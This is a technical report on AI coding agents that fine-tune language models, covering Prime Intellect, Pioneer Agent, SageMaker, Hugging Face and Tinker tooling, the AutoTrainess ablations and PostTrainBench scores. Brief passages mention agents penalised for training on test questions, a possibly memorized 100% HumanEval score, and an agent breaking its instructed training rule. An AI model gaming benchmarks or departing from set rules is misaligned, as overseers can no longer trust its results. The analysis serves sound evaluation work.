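The guide's example no longer works as written. Prime Intellect recorded it on the shared LoRA service, which has since closed, and has also removed the deployment of adapters. The format of the configuration file has changed too, as a comparison of the calendar example with the company's current example shows:

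| | Calendar guide as recorded | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per task | rollouts_per_example | group_size, in a separate block |
| Length limit | max_tokens | max_completion_tokens |
| Environment | One ID and its arguments | Separate entries for tasks, harness and runtime |
| GPUs | Not in the file | Number for training and number for generating answers |
| Secret keys | File named in the configuration | Passed in at launch |
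| Weights after the run | Adapter, automatically | Nothing, unless the customer asks for checkpoints and attaches storage |
| Using the model | One click to deploy | Download, convert and serve it |

A coding agent's model learned about these services from text written before its training ended, so an agent that relies on memory may well produce the old file. That mistake should be easy to correct, because the service rejects a faulty file at no charge and the agent can read the error message and try again.

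Leaving out the checkpoint settings is much worse, because the configuration file is still valid without them. The reward rises, and the customer pays for what Prime Intellect calls "dashboard metrics and no model". An agent watching the logs would see a successful run, so it can avoid the loss only by reading the current documentation before the launch.

Current instructions can also cover only part of the job. Prime Intellect's letter-sorting example uses one package for the test before training and a different set of tasks for training, because the older package does not work with the hosted training software. An agent could therefore test an environment successfully and still be unable to train on it. The guide also contains some outdated text. The introduction to the current version still says the finished model will be deployed for inference, but the end says the customer must download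 a checkpoint instead.

Prime Intellect puts a notice at the top of its documentation pages that directs readers to a complete index in plain text, a convenient format for an agent. The setup command also downloads copies of instruction files into the workspace, so a workspace created before the change may still contain the old advice unless someone has updated it.

### Pioneer Agent's training loop

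Neither Inkling's run nor the calendar guide comes with scores from before and after. For those, the best source is Atreja, White and colleagues (2026), in *Pioneer Agent*, who built an agent at the company Fastino Labs and ran it on eight benchmark tasks. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 makes the decisions, and Tinker trains the larger models. The agent can search the web, run commands, read files and edit them. It starts from a request as short as "fine-tune Llama 3.2-3B on ARC-Challenge" and then works through a loop:

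1. It looks for datasets and published scores, and downloads the benchmark's own data if it exists.
2. It sets aside a validation set, which stays fixed and out of the training data.
3. It builds a training set of roughly two-thirds ordinary examples and one-third "hard negatives", which look similar but have a different correct answer.
4. It trains at least two versions in parallel and scores them on the validation set.
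5. It reads the failures, decides what to change and trains again.

Fastino's engineers wrote rules for the fifth step. The agent should rebuild the data if the score is below 0.80, adjust the hyperparameters if it is between 0.80 and 0.95, and add two or three examples for each kind of remaining error if it is above 0.95. The agent goes back to the previous version if a new one scores lower. It normally stops once the score passes 0.96, but it may lower that target if it concludes that the model can't do better.

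For one of the eight tasks, ARC-Challenge with the smaller Llama model, the agent also kept a graph of its experiments, so that it could return to an earlier one or combine two. It ranked the experiments by

priority = average score of later experiments + c · √(ln N / n)

where N is the number of experiments so far and n is the number of times the search has visited this one. The second term favours experiments that the agent has hardly explored. The constant c is not really constant, since Claude adjusts it by judgement as the search goes on. On the other seven tasks the agent simply went from one experiment to the next.

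The engineers also supplied functions for training and using a model. The agent calls train() with a dataset, a base model, the number of passes, the learning rate, the batch size and the LoRA rank. The function formats the text, masks the prompts, runs the Tinker loop and returns a reference to the saved weights. The agent passes that reference to infer() to get answers from the new model, or to a third function that sends up to 20 requests at once. These functions remove most of the chances to make a technical mistake. The agent can't choose the training method, because train() does only SFT with LoRA, but it still chooses the data, the hyperparameters and the form of the answers.

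Atreja and colleagues argue that effective strategies emerged from feedback alone, since nobody told the agent which one to use on a given task. Their main example is chain-of-thought training, in which the model learns to write out its reasoning before it answers. But the agent's standing rules for data already include having a stronger model write such reasoning, so the agent discovered only where the technique helped and which stronger model wrote the more useful examples.

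The results for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, are better evidence of judgement. The score never got near 0.80, so the rules called for new data. The agent instead got its best result by cutting training to two passes and setting the batch size to 16, which raised accuracy from between 30% and 40% to 43.7%.

### Eight benchmarks and the answer format

Llama 3.2-3B is a base model in these experiments, while Qwen3-8B had already been trained to follow instructions. GLiNER2 is a small model that sorts and labels text but does not write it. ROUGE-2 measures how many two-word sequences a summary shares with one written by a person. F1 combines the share of flagged messages that are spam with the share of spam the model catches.

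| Task | Model | Before | After | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, science questions | Llama 3.2-3B | 5.3% | 72.6% | 11 |
| GSM8K, maths problems | Llama 3.2-3B | about 8% | 43.7% | 10 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | Llama 3.2-3B | about 0% | 48.6% | 9 |
| ARC-Challenge, science questions | Qwen3-8B | 91.7% | 93.3% | 13 |
| HumanEval, Python problems | Qwen3-8B | 71.3% | 92.7% | 4 |
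| XSum, news summaries | Qwen3-8B | ROUGE-2 6.9 | 17.9 | 13 |
| SAMSum, chat summaries | Qwen3-8B | ROUGE-2 13.4 | 25.4 | 11 |
| SMS Spam, text messages | GLiNER2 | F1 0.159 | 0.997 | 10 |

Every score rose, but some starting scores were very low for reasons that have little to do with ability. In the clearest case, Llama scored 5.3% on ARC-Challenge because it often wrote another question instead of choosing an answer. Random guessing would score about 25%, since most of the questions have four options.

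The agent's first training run raised the score from 5.3% to 48.1%, and more data raised it to 61.3%. Atreja and colleagues call this whole increase format learning. By that count, format learning accounts for 56.0 of the 67.3 points gained, or 83%. A stricter count would include only the rise from 5.3% to 25%, the score expected from guessing, and would put the share at 29%. The true share is probably somewhere in between, because the same examples could teach Llama both how to format its answers and how to choose better ones.

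Chain-of-thought training then raised the score to 68.6%. Atreja and colleagues credit it with a gain of about 21 points over the first run, but the gain over the best previous run was 7.3 points. Using reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 and adding more data brought the score to its final 72.6%. The last five of the 11 rounds brought no improvement.

TriviaQA looks like an even clearer example of a score improving because the model learned the answer format. Llama went from about 0% to 48.6% after training on 3,000 examples, which teach very little about the answers to other trivia questions. Most of the facts must already have been in the model, and training taught it to give short answers that the scoring program could recognize. The agent stopped after concluding that 89% of the remaining errors were gaps in the model's knowledge.

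On GSM8K, by contrast, Llama probably did get better at the task. The prompt in the baseline test contained five worked examples, so Llama had already seen the format when it scored about 8%. The first training run, on 300 examples, raised the score to only 11.8%, and most of the gain came later, with the full 7,473 examples and better settings.

The summaries improved partly because they got shorter. On XSum, training cut the average length from 32.6 words to 21, closer to that of the benchmark's reference summaries. On SAMSum, the largest improvement came from a new prompt that asked for one to three sentences about the main outcome. The untrained Qwen model could have used the same prompt, so the table overstates the effect of training.

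The rise in the spam score from 0.159 to 0.997 is less impressive than it looks. About 13% of the messages are spam, so labeling every message spam would score about 0.23, more than the untrained model. The agent's first four parallel runs already reached 0.983, with five errors left. The agent then added 55 examples aimed at those errors, and the final score corresponds to about one error. Because it had studied the mistakes on the validation set before writing the examples, it is hard to tell whether the last four corrections would carry over to other messages.

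The gain on HumanEval is the most convincing of the large gains. The agent took Qwen3-8B, which had already learned to follow instructions, and trained it on 374 problems from a separate benchmark, MBPP. The model then solved 152 of 164 HumanEval problems, up from 117. That is a gain of 35 problems, compared with about six in Codex's run on Hugging Face. Chance probably doesn't explain a gain that large, though better code formatting could account for some of it. In another experiment, the agent reached 100% by training the model on 173 of its own correct outputs. If those were answers to HumanEval problems, the score reflects memorization, and Atreja and colleagues were right to leave it out of their main result.

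All eight final scores come from the validation sets that the agent used to choose the best version. Picking the highest of a dozen scores on the same questions favours lucky runs as well as good ones. This matters little for a gain of 60 points but a lot for the 1.6 points that Qwen gained on ARC-Challenge after 13 rounds. The first of those rounds lowered the score to 87.8%.

### Cost and repairs to a deployed model

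Atreja and colleagues estimate that the agent uses about 4 million tokens in a 12-hour run, which cost $24 at Claude's prices. The Llama run on ARC-Challenge cost $36 in total, so the tokens cost twice as much as the training and the agent's machine combined. The HumanEval run cost about $12 and the XSum run about $55.

The agent's performance also depends on how people describe the task. In one run, accuracy fell to 11% because the agent tested the model without the system prompt that its instructions required. Clearer descriptions made runs 2.3 times as efficient.

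Fastino's Pioneer Agent can also repair a model that is already in use. Atreja and colleagues report that it raised the accuracy of a classifier of customer requests from 84.9% to 99.3%, but these figures come from different sets of requests. The first covers all 2,999 requests, while the second covers only the 453 that the old model got wrong. The agent trains on corrected versions of such failures and then tests on the same failures, so the new model may have just learned the answers. It kept 197 of 198 earlier correct answers, so the repair did little damage.

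A controlled experiment on GSM8K shows more clearly what the agent's choices added. Some of the training problems were spoiled, such as one in which "bought" had become "didn't buy" while the answer stayed the same. On 572 held-out questions, Qwen scored 56.6% before training, 64.4% after training on all the data, 72.2% after training on data the agent had filtered, and 71.2% after training on only the clean data. The agent was clearly good at removing bad examples, but each score has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so its result can't reliably be distinguished from the result with clean data.

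### SageMaker's guided workflow

Amazon has added a similar loop to SageMaker AI, its cloud service for building and running models. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI launches AI agent experience for model customization* (May 4, 2026) describes skills that guide a coding agent from defining the task to deploying the model. The user can work with Claude Code, GitHub's Copilot or Amazon's own agent, Kiro. The agent can run SFT, DPO or RL, and it uses another language model to judge the result. According to The Decoder's *Amazon brings agentic fine tuning to SageMaker*, there are nine skills, and the agent recommends the training method and delivers its work as code notebooks that the user can edit.

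The later SageMaker AI optimizer decides more of the strategy itself. In AWS's *Model customization on Amazon SageMaker AI*, the user describes a task and sets targets for quality, speed and cost. The agent builds a test from the user's data, labels the examples and sends the uncertain ones to human experts. It then tries the cheapest remedy first, which may be a better prompt, and fine-tunes only if needed. None of the Hugging Face prompts left open the option of not fine-tuning. The user must approve any step that costs money. Once the model is in use, requests on which it misses the targets become training data for the next round.

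Amazon also offers a service for people who write their own training loop, with the same sample, forward_backward and optim_step calls as Tinker. AWS promised that its agent would shorten a process of months to days or hours, but it published no before-and-after scores from a job that an agent had run. One of the customers AWS quotes, Collinear AI, shortened its experiments by 90%, but it credits the hosted training service and does not mention the agent.

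## The case that the tools do much of the work

The agents in these demonstrations usually started with prepared files. Hugging Face wrote that its training skill teaches Claude "everything it needs to know about training". Prime Intellect found that coding agents can often build a fairly simple environment in one attempt if they have the files from its setup command and a detailed prompt. This suggests that engineers made many of the decisions in advance, when they wrote the skills, default settings and helper programs, and that the agent mostly looked them up. The files are public, so anyone can check which decisions the engineers made.

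### Hugging Face's table of machines

The skill file from Hugging Face has a table for choosing a machine:

| Model size (parameters) | Recommended machine | Approximate price per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 billion | t4-small | $0.75 |
| 1 to 3 billion | t4-medium or l4x1 | $1.50–2.50 |
| 3 to 7 billion | a10g-small or a10g-large | $3.50–5 |
| 7 to 13 billion | a10g-large or a100-large, with LoRA | $5–10 |
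| Above 13 billion | a100-large or a10g-largex2, with LoRA | $10–20 |

In the December tutorial, Claude Code chose a t4-small at about $0.75 an hour, which is the first row of this table. The file also has an example of what the agent should tell the user after submitting a job, including a link, an expected time and an estimated cost. The file and the tutorial use the same placeholder job number, abc123xyz.

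Hugging Face's guidance on LoRA is less consistent. According to the tutorial, the agent uses LoRA automatically for models above 3 billion parameters, but the skill file puts the threshold at 7 billion. The file's sample script, which Codex may have copied, applies LoRA to a model with half a billion parameters. An agent that adapts the sample will use LoRA on a model of any size, without anyone deciding that the model needs it.

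The same script sets a LoRA rank of 16, makes three passes through the data and holds out 10% of the examples to check the loss every 50 steps. It doesn't set a learning rate, so a job copied from it runs at the training library's default. Elsewhere in the file, Hugging Face suggests 50 to 100 examples for a demonstration and at least 1,000 for serious use, and a time limit 20% to 30% longer than the job is expected to take. Nearly all of the file's advice on data concerns size and format, so the agent or the user still has to find examples that teach the model something useful.

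### Tinker's research skill

Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker Cookbook* goes further into strategy. It offers Claude Code users a research skill for planning and running experiments, and a debug skill for slow training, hangs, mismatched output and errors.

SkillsMP's *Tinker Research*, a copy of the research skill in an online directory, sets out seven steps for the agent: understand the problem, learn what kind of model it is training, set up the evaluation, check the data, write a plan, run and monitor the experiments, and record what it learned. The agent should look for earlier work before it starts, and modify the closest existing recipe instead of writing a training program from scratch. The recipes cover SFT, DPO, RL and distillation, in which a small model learns from a stronger one. Each recipe comes with launch commands and expected results.

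The skill also suggests starting values:

| Method | Learning rate | LoRA rank | Other advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.0001 to 0.0005 | 32 | Measure batch size in tokens |
| RL | 0.00001 to 0.00004 | 32 | 4 to 16 answers per question |
| DPO | About 0.00001 | 32 | Set β to 0.1; start from a model already trained with SFT |
| Distillation | About 0.0001 | 128 | A higher rank helps |

Tinker has a helper function that returns a learning rate for whichever model the agent names, and its list of common mistakes warns that LoRA needs a rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning. That warning might have stopped Codex from lowering its rate on Hugging Face. An agent that gets the rate right on Tinker hasn't necessarily shown better judgement than Codex, because it may just have read the warning.

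The two companies also give agents opposite instructions about monitoring a run. Thinking Machines tells the agent to read the results of the first five to ten steps and then check again every ten to twenty steps. Hugging Face tells it to wait until the user asks before checking. The same agent could therefore look diligent or careless depending on which service it uses.

Some of the Tinker advice settles strategy choices, such as running SFT before DPO, or preferring models that use only a small share of their parameters at a time because they cost less to train. The agent and the user still have to decide what to investigate and how to interpret a disappointing result.

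### Lab's starter files

Prime Intellect's *lab setup* lists the files that the company's setup command puts in a customer's workspace: a general instruction file for agents, a pointer to it for Claude, a file about environments, a folder of skills, and starter configurations for training, evaluation and prompt optimization.

Prime Intellect's *Training* includes a configuration file in which the customer picks one of four Qwen models by activating its line. The file already sets 100 steps, a batch of 128 attempts and eight attempts per task. The calendar run used the same three numbers. The person had not asked for 100 steps, so the agent probably took that number from a starter file.

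Prime Intellect's *Train With Environments*, the skill for RL runs, recommends 128 and eight for quick tests and simple environments, and 512 and 16 for harder ones. Before training, the agent should run 20 tasks three times each with a small GPT-4.1 model and confirm that the rewards vary. If the reward stays near zero during training, the agent should suspect that the task is too hard or that the scoring or the instructions don't fit it. If the reward swings wildly, it should lower the learning rate or sample more attempts per task. An agent that follows this advice will seem to have diagnosed the run from experience. The agent must still ask the person whether to publish the environment or keep it private.

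### AutoTrainess

Reading the files shows what an agent could have copied, but not how much that help improves its results. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *AutoTrainess*, measured this in June by giving the same agents the same jobs with and without a set of tools. Under the rules of the PostTrainBench benchmark, the agent got a base model, a target test, one GPU and ten hours for each job. Each agent had 28 jobs, one for every pairing of four base models with seven tests.

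AutoTrainess consists of instructions and scripts that take the agent through a repeating cycle:

1. Plan. The agent names the main problem in its latest results, the change it will make and the result that would count as success.
2. Prepare data. It chooses sources and builds a dataset, then compares the examples with what the test program will show the model. If they don't match, it rebuilds the dataset or looks for another source.
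3. Train. It uses a supplied script for LlamaFactory, an open-source training library, and starts with a small trial. The instructions rule out other libraries and custom training loops. SFT must update all of the model's parameters, and RL is allowed only if recent results support it.
4. Evaluate. It runs the official test, with at least 32 questions or 5% of the total, whichever is larger, before it compares two versions. It then reads 15 random answers and classifies the main failures as problems with the data, the training or the prompt format.
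5. Record. It writes down the settings, the score, the likely explanation and the next step.

Unless the person has set a target score, the agent may not decide for itself that it has finished.

The scores below are weighted averages over the seven tests. The untrained models averaged 7.53 and the official instruct models 51.14.

| Agent | Command line only | With AutoTrainess | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
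| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 23.21 | 26.94 | +3.73 |
| GPT-5.4 in OpenCode | 19.71 | 23.35 | +3.64 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenCode | 12.13 | 19.58 | +7.45 |

All three agents did better with the tools, but the weakest gained the most. With only a command line, GPT-5.4 in Codex raised the average score by 15.7 points over the untrained models. The tools added another 3.7 points, so they account for about a fifth of its total improvement. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a cheaper Chinese model, they account for about three-fifths.

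Most of GPT-5.4's gain from the tools came from one or two tests. In Codex, about nine-tenths of the difference comes from BFCL, which tests whether a model can call software functions in the right format, and GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. In OpenCode, BFCL alone accounts for about nine-tenths. Without the tools, the OpenCode agent's four models scored 98%, 0%, 0% and 97% on BFCL; with them, all four scored between 90% and 95%. GPT-5.4 could train a model to call functions without the tools, but half of those attempts failed completely.

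Other results look like failed runs too. This agent's final scores with Qwen3-4B on HumanEval and GSM8K match the untrained model's to two decimal places, so it probably submitted a model that training had not changed. The tools therefore seem to have helped GPT-5.4 more by making its runs reliable than by giving it knowledge.

The tools gave little help on the hardest tests. On AIME, a maths competition, the average for GPT-5.4 in Codex fell from 3.33% without the tools to 1.67% with them. On ArenaHard, a writing test, it rose from 2.79% to 4.65%, but the official instruct models averaged 70.21%.

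### Removing one part at a time

Yu and colleagues then removed one part at a time and ran GPT-5.4 in Codex on Qwen3-4B. They also counted how often the agent submitted a newly trained model for evaluation and how many improvements it kept.

| Version | Score | Trained models evaluated | Improvements kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 32.6 | 111 | 7 |
| No data tools | 29.1 | 95 | 4 |
| No training tools | 20.2 | 58 | 7 |
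| No evaluation tools | 24.0 | 70 | 4 |
| No planning or records | 24.1 | 30 | 2 |
| Command line only | 26.7 | 86 | 5 |

Three of the four incomplete versions scored below the command-line agent, which had no special tools and scored 26.7. The 12.4-point loss from removing the training tools therefore can't be the value of those tools alone. The parts probably depend on one another. The general instructions still require the full cycle when one part is missing, and the evaluation step looks for a finished model in a particular folder. Without the training tools, training commands failed no more often, but the share of evaluation commands that failed rose from 7.6% to 12.0%. Yu and colleagues think this was because the agent no longer had the conventions for where to put its models.

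Chance may also have strongly affected the order of these versions, since Yu and colleagues give only one score for each. BFCL makes up about 7.5% of the total score, so a single BFCL run that ends at 0% instead of 100% lowers the total by about 7.5 points. That is close to the loss from removing the evaluation tools, and GPT-5.4 in OpenCode had two such failures in four attempts.

The instructions changed what the agents did. The agent created synthetic examples 22 times with the data instructions and only four times without them. Those instructions suggest synthetic data when existing sources differ too much from the test, so they account for much of what might look like the agent's own idea. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, the agent without evaluation instructions kept the same data and tried different random seeds and training settings. With the instructions, it wrote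 new examples to address weaknesses the test had revealed, such as travel advice and safety in several languages.

On the same model and test, the command-line agent alone scored 21.09% and the agent with all the tools scored 18.20%, so what sounds like better research didn't lead to a better result.

### ml-intern and the 25% line

Hugging Face presented its agent, ml-intern, as an improvement on a general coding agent. According to Doolpa's *Hugging Face Open-Sources ml-intern* (2026), a report on the April launch, ml-intern raised Qwen3-1.7B's score on GPQA from about 10% to 32% in under ten hours. Claude Code reached 22.99% on the same task when Hugging Face measured it.

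Each GPQA question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. The model's starting score of 10% suggests it had the same trouble with answer format that Llama had on ARC-Challenge. Teaching it to end every answer with one of the four letters could bring it to about 25% without making it any better at science. That would account for 15 of the 22 points ml-intern gained, or about two-thirds.

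Random guessing would score about 25% on GPQA's main set, with a standard error of about 2 points over its 448 questions. ml-intern's 32% is more than three standard errors higher, so the difference is probably not luck. Claude Code's 22.99% is about one standard error below guessing, so its model may have learned the answer format and little else. Alternatively, the model may have known some of the science but given unreadable answers to other questions.

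ml-intern also differed from Claude Code in more than one respect. Hugging Face built it to read research papers, search for datasets and run SFT, with its own scaffold and instructions. To find out what the tools contributed, someone would have to run both systems with the same language model and the same computing budget, several times each. A single comparison can be misleading, as the AutoTrainess results for the same model and test show:

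| Agent training Qwen3-1.7B | GPQA, command line only | GPQA, with AutoTrainess |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 11.16% | 29.91% |
| GPT-5.4 in OpenCode | 25.67% | 29.46% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenCode | 14.06% | 30.13% |

The untrained model scored 14.06% here and the official instruct model 35.49%. With only a command line, GPT-5.4 scored 14.5 points higher in OpenCode than in Codex, a bigger gap than the nine points between ml-intern and Claude Code. A different scaffold or a luckier run can change the score that much even without special tools.

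The right-hand column is some of the best evidence for the view that the results come from the tools rather than the agents. The agents scored very differently on their own, but with the same instructions they finished within 0.7 points of one another. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose unaided score was the same as the untrained model's, finished first. The instructions require an agent to inspect the test program and copy its answer format, which is just what a model scoring below 25% needs. They didn't always help the weaker agent, though. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash trained the larger Qwen3-4B for GPQA with the tools, the final score was still that of the untrained model, 13.39%.

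### Saving labour and making choices

Human engineers also read documentation, copy settings from earlier projects and use libraries that other people wrote, and we still say they trained the model. Yu and colleagues make this comparison too. They designed AutoTrainess to give agents the kind of accumulated experience that engineers draw on.

The comparison is fair for labour-saving tools, which carry out a decision the user has already made. Tinker's forward_backward function, for example, accepts whatever data and loss the user sends. A choice-making tool supplies the decision, as Hugging Face's table does for which machine to use. A tool is labour-saving if two agents with different plans can each still carry out their own plan with it, and choice-making if both end up doing the same thing.

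Many tools do some of each:

| Tool | Labour it saves | Choice it makes |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face Jobs | Starting a machine and loading software | None |
| Hugging Face's machine table | Comparing specifications and prices | The machine |
| Tinker's learning-rate function | Trial runs at different rates | The rate, unless the agent overrides it |
| Lab's starter configuration | Writing the file | Steps, batch size and attempts per task, unless the agent changes them |
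| AutoTrainess's training script | Writing and debugging a training loop | The library |
| AutoTrainess's answer sampler | Collecting answers to read | None; the agent must explain the failures |

Some developers use the software to limit which settings an agent can change. Nous Research's *RL Training*, a guide to training with the company's Hermes agent, describes some settings that the agent can change and others that are locked. The agent can change the number of answers per question, 16 by default, and the batch size, 128 by default. A good value in a locked field isn't evidence of the agent's judgement, because the agent couldn't have changed it.

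Defaults and written rules are harder to classify, because an agent can ignore them. The AutoTrainess instructions allow only full fine-tuning for SFT, but on the writing test an agent switched to LoRA late in a run to preserve the base model's writing quality, and its score improved. Switching broke the rule but showed more judgement than reaching the same score by following the instructions would have. When an agent keeps a default, an observer usually can't tell whether it considered the alternatives.

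The comparison with human engineers also conflates whether anyone helped during the run with whether the agent knew what to do. An agent that reads a table, picks the recommended GPU and starts the job has worked without human help, but it has shown only that it can follow the table. The same is true of an engineer who does this, though employers usually have other evidence of what an engineer can do when the table is wrong.

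By this standard, Claude Code's choice of a t4-small is almost no evidence of the agent's ability. The result from ml-intern is stronger evidence than a similar score from a supplied recipe would be. A tool that searches for papers and datasets saves a lot of reading, but the agent still has to decide which paper is relevant and which data to use.

A customer who only wants a working model has little reason to care whether the agent or an engineer at Thinking Machines chose the learning rate, but the difference matters a great deal to anyone predicting how the agent will do on a job for which nobody has written a skill. The command-line scores are a better guide to performance on such jobs, and GPT-5.4 in Codex got about four-fifths of its improvement without AutoTrainess.

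## How agents perform on a bare GPU without a training service

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, March 2026), the source of those command-line scores, tests whether agents can fine-tune a model when nobody has prepared the pipeline. For each of the 28 jobs, the agent gets ten hours on one Nvidia H100 GPU and an internet connection, but no starter code, training data or suggested settings. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, no person may step in during the run.

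The base models are Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B from Alibaba, SmolLM3-3B from Hugging Face and Gemma-3-4B from Google. The agent can run the official test program at any time, but it may not change that program, train on the test questions or submit a different model. Another language model checks the agent's code for violations, and a job that breaks the rules gets the untrained model's score.

The GPU is called bare because the agent uses it without a company's training service. The agents could still download open-source software, and all of them used Hugging Face's training libraries for SFT. These libraries run the training loop, but the agent still has to install them, fit the model into memory, format the data and save the finished weights in a form that other programs can load.

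### How seven scores become one

Rank and colleagues average each test over the four models and then combine the seven averages. Each test's weight depends on how much the official instruct models improve on the untrained ones:

weight = 1 / (official score − untrained score)

The weights are then scaled to add up to 1. On AIME, the official models averaged 29.2% and the untrained ones 1.7%, a gap of 27.5 points. On BFCL, the gap was 83.5 points. One point on AIME therefore counts about three times as much as one point on BFCL.

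Under this formula, closing the whole gap on any test adds 6.2 points to the total. An agent that scores 7.5% has made no net improvement, and one that scores 51.1% has matched the official models on average. The weights below are derived from the published scores, and the Opus 4.6 column is for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 working in Claude Code.

| Test | Weight | Untrained | Untrained, with examples in the prompt | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Official instruct |
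|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, competition maths | 22.6% | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| GPQA, science questions | 22.5% | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| HealthBench, medical conversations | 18.4% | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| HumanEval, Python problems | 10.6% | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| GSM8K, school maths | 9.3% | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| ArenaHard, creative writing | 9.0% | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
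| BFCL, function calling | 7.5% | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| Weighted average | | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

Opus 4.6 had the best average in March, 23.2%, which is 36% of the way from the untrained models' score to the official models' score. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 21.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 21.4%. All three had three runs each, with standard deviations between 1.1 and 2.4 points, so another set of runs could easily have ranked them differently.

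BFCL has the smallest weight but contributed the most to Opus 4.6's gain, 5.5 of the 15.7 points. GPQA contributed 3.8 points, 3.7 of them from reaching 25%, the score expected from random guessing. Only three of the 22 combinations of agent and scaffold averaged above 25% on GPQA.

### What a few examples in the prompt can do

The untrained models scored so low partly because of how Rank and colleagues tested them. They put every question in a chat template, a set of markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, and base models often fail to answer in the expected form. They also gave the models no worked examples, except on GSM8K. They kept this format fixed so that an agent could raise the score only by training.

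For comparison, the same base models were tested with a few worked examples in the prompt and without the chat template. Their average score rose from 7.5% to 18.1% with no change to their weights. The models could already do much of what the tests required, and the examples showed them what an answer should look like. On GSM8K, the template may have been the main obstacle, because scores rose from 20.4% to 45.0% even though the standard test already included ten worked examples.

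The models that Opus 4.6 trained in ten hours on an H100 scored 5.1 points higher than models that were only given examples in their prompts. That whole lead came from BFCL, which tests function calling. On the other six tests combined, the trained models scored about half a weighted point lower.

Some agents did better than that on particular tests. GPT-5.2 reached 55.9% on GSM8K, against 45.0% for the untrained models given examples in the prompt, and its scores varied little across three runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 40.2% on HumanEval, against 31.5%. A trained model is also more convenient, because its user doesn't have to write examples into a long prompt. But not all of the rise from 7.5% to 23.2% is new ability that the agents taught the models.

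### Beating the official model at one skill

On a few of the 28 jobs, an agent's model beat the official version. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, an OpenAI coding model, trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, while Google's instruct version scored 67%. An agent also trained SmolLM3-3B to 91% on the same test, compared with 84% for Hugging Face's official version.

The agents' narrower aim helps explain how they got these results with one GPU in ten hours, when official training can take thousands of GPU hours. Google needed one set of weights that could chat, reason, write code, handle many languages and refuse dangerous requests. The agent could use every training example to teach one kind of output. In BFCL, the model receives a request and a function description and must write a call with exactly the right values, a narrow skill that a program can check instantly.

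The Gemma result doesn't show how training affected the model's other abilities, because Rank and colleagues scored each model only on its target test. A model trained for one test may have become much worse at other tasks, as burtenshaw's Gemma did after training on contest problems. The SmolLM3 result is harder to explain by specialization alone, since Hugging Face had trained the official version to use tools.

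The 89% is also far above the 30.8% that GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged over all its jobs on BFCL, though some of the low scores are penalties for training on the test questions. As in the AutoTrainess experiments, runs on BFCL tend to end either very high or near zero, which suggests that most of the difficulty is getting the format of the function call right.

Rank and colleagues list a third win, on GPQA, where an agent's Gemma scored 33% and the official version scored 31%. With 448 questions, the difference has a standard error of about three points, so it could easily be luck, though they call the gain substantial.

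### Scores since March 2026

The scores have risen quickly. The table shows how much of the distance between the untrained and official models each agent covered.

| Agent or comparison | Score | Share of the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained base models | 7.5% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, released September 2025 | 9.9% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, released November 2025 | 17.1% | 22% |
| Base models with examples in the prompt | 18.1% | 24% |
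| Claude Opus 4.6, best in March 2026 | 23.2% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 with the AutoTrainess tools, June 2026 | 26.9% | 45% |
| Best agent in the ICML 2026 version | 27.9% | 47% |
| Official instruct models | 51.1% | 100% |

According to the changelog on the PostTrainBench benchmark's website, Claude Opus 4.7 took first place on April 24, and GPT-5.5 joined the list on April 29. The version of *PostTrainBench* for ICML, a machine-learning conference, reports a score of 27.9% for the best agent.

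A score of 27.9% requires gains beyond formatting and function calling. If an agent's models scored 100% on BFCL and matched the untrained models given examples on the other six tests, their weighted average would be 25.4%. The agent must therefore have gained at least 2.5 weighted points beyond what the examples provide. Rank and colleagues had expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers. They thought that going much further would take RL, distillation from stronger models, or new methods.

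By early August 2026, a more specialized system called Locus led PostTrainBench, according to the newsletter issue *Locus, Copilot Workloads, Cloudflare Computer, GPT-Live* (highlearningrate, 2026), so the record is above 27.9%. Locus runs AI research on its own for several days at a time. Intology (2025) introduced it in November 2025 and reported that it beat human experts on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Working at a larger scale, Locus also beat the official version of Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest of the four models. Intology has put a model that Locus trained into use through the company Bubble.

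The win over the official Qwen model matters more than first place on the leaderboard, because earlier agents had beaten official models only on single tests, after training only for that test. How much stronger this result is than those earlier wins depends on how much computing power Locus used and how broad the comparison was. highlearningrate recommended asking for both details, along with tests the system had not seen and a recipe others could repeat.

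### Opus 4.5 trains Gemma for HumanEval

Rank and colleagues published a condensed log of one job, in which Claude Opus 4.5 worked in Claude Code to train Gemma-3-4B for HumanEval. The log shows what an agent has to deal with on a bare GPU and, unlike the Hugging Face tutorials, includes failures.

Opus 4.5 began by listing seven tasks and confirming that it had an H100. It then tested Gemma on 20 problems before training it, and Gemma solved none. Opus 4.5 searched the web for Magicoder, a public dataset of coding instructions, and wrote a script for SFT with LoRA. To prevent contamination, the script discarded any example that defined a function with the same name as one in HumanEval. Opus 4.5 listed more than 70 such names. This kind of filter misses copied problems if the function has been renamed.

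The first training run was set to make two passes over 203,178 examples. The command hit a time limit after 5 hours and 43 minutes, with 38% of the 25,398 steps finished. At that speed the whole run would have taken about 15 hours, five more than Opus 4.5 had for the entire job. The agent could have learned this from a one-minute trial before the launch, or from the progress bar's estimate of the time remaining in the first few minutes of the run.

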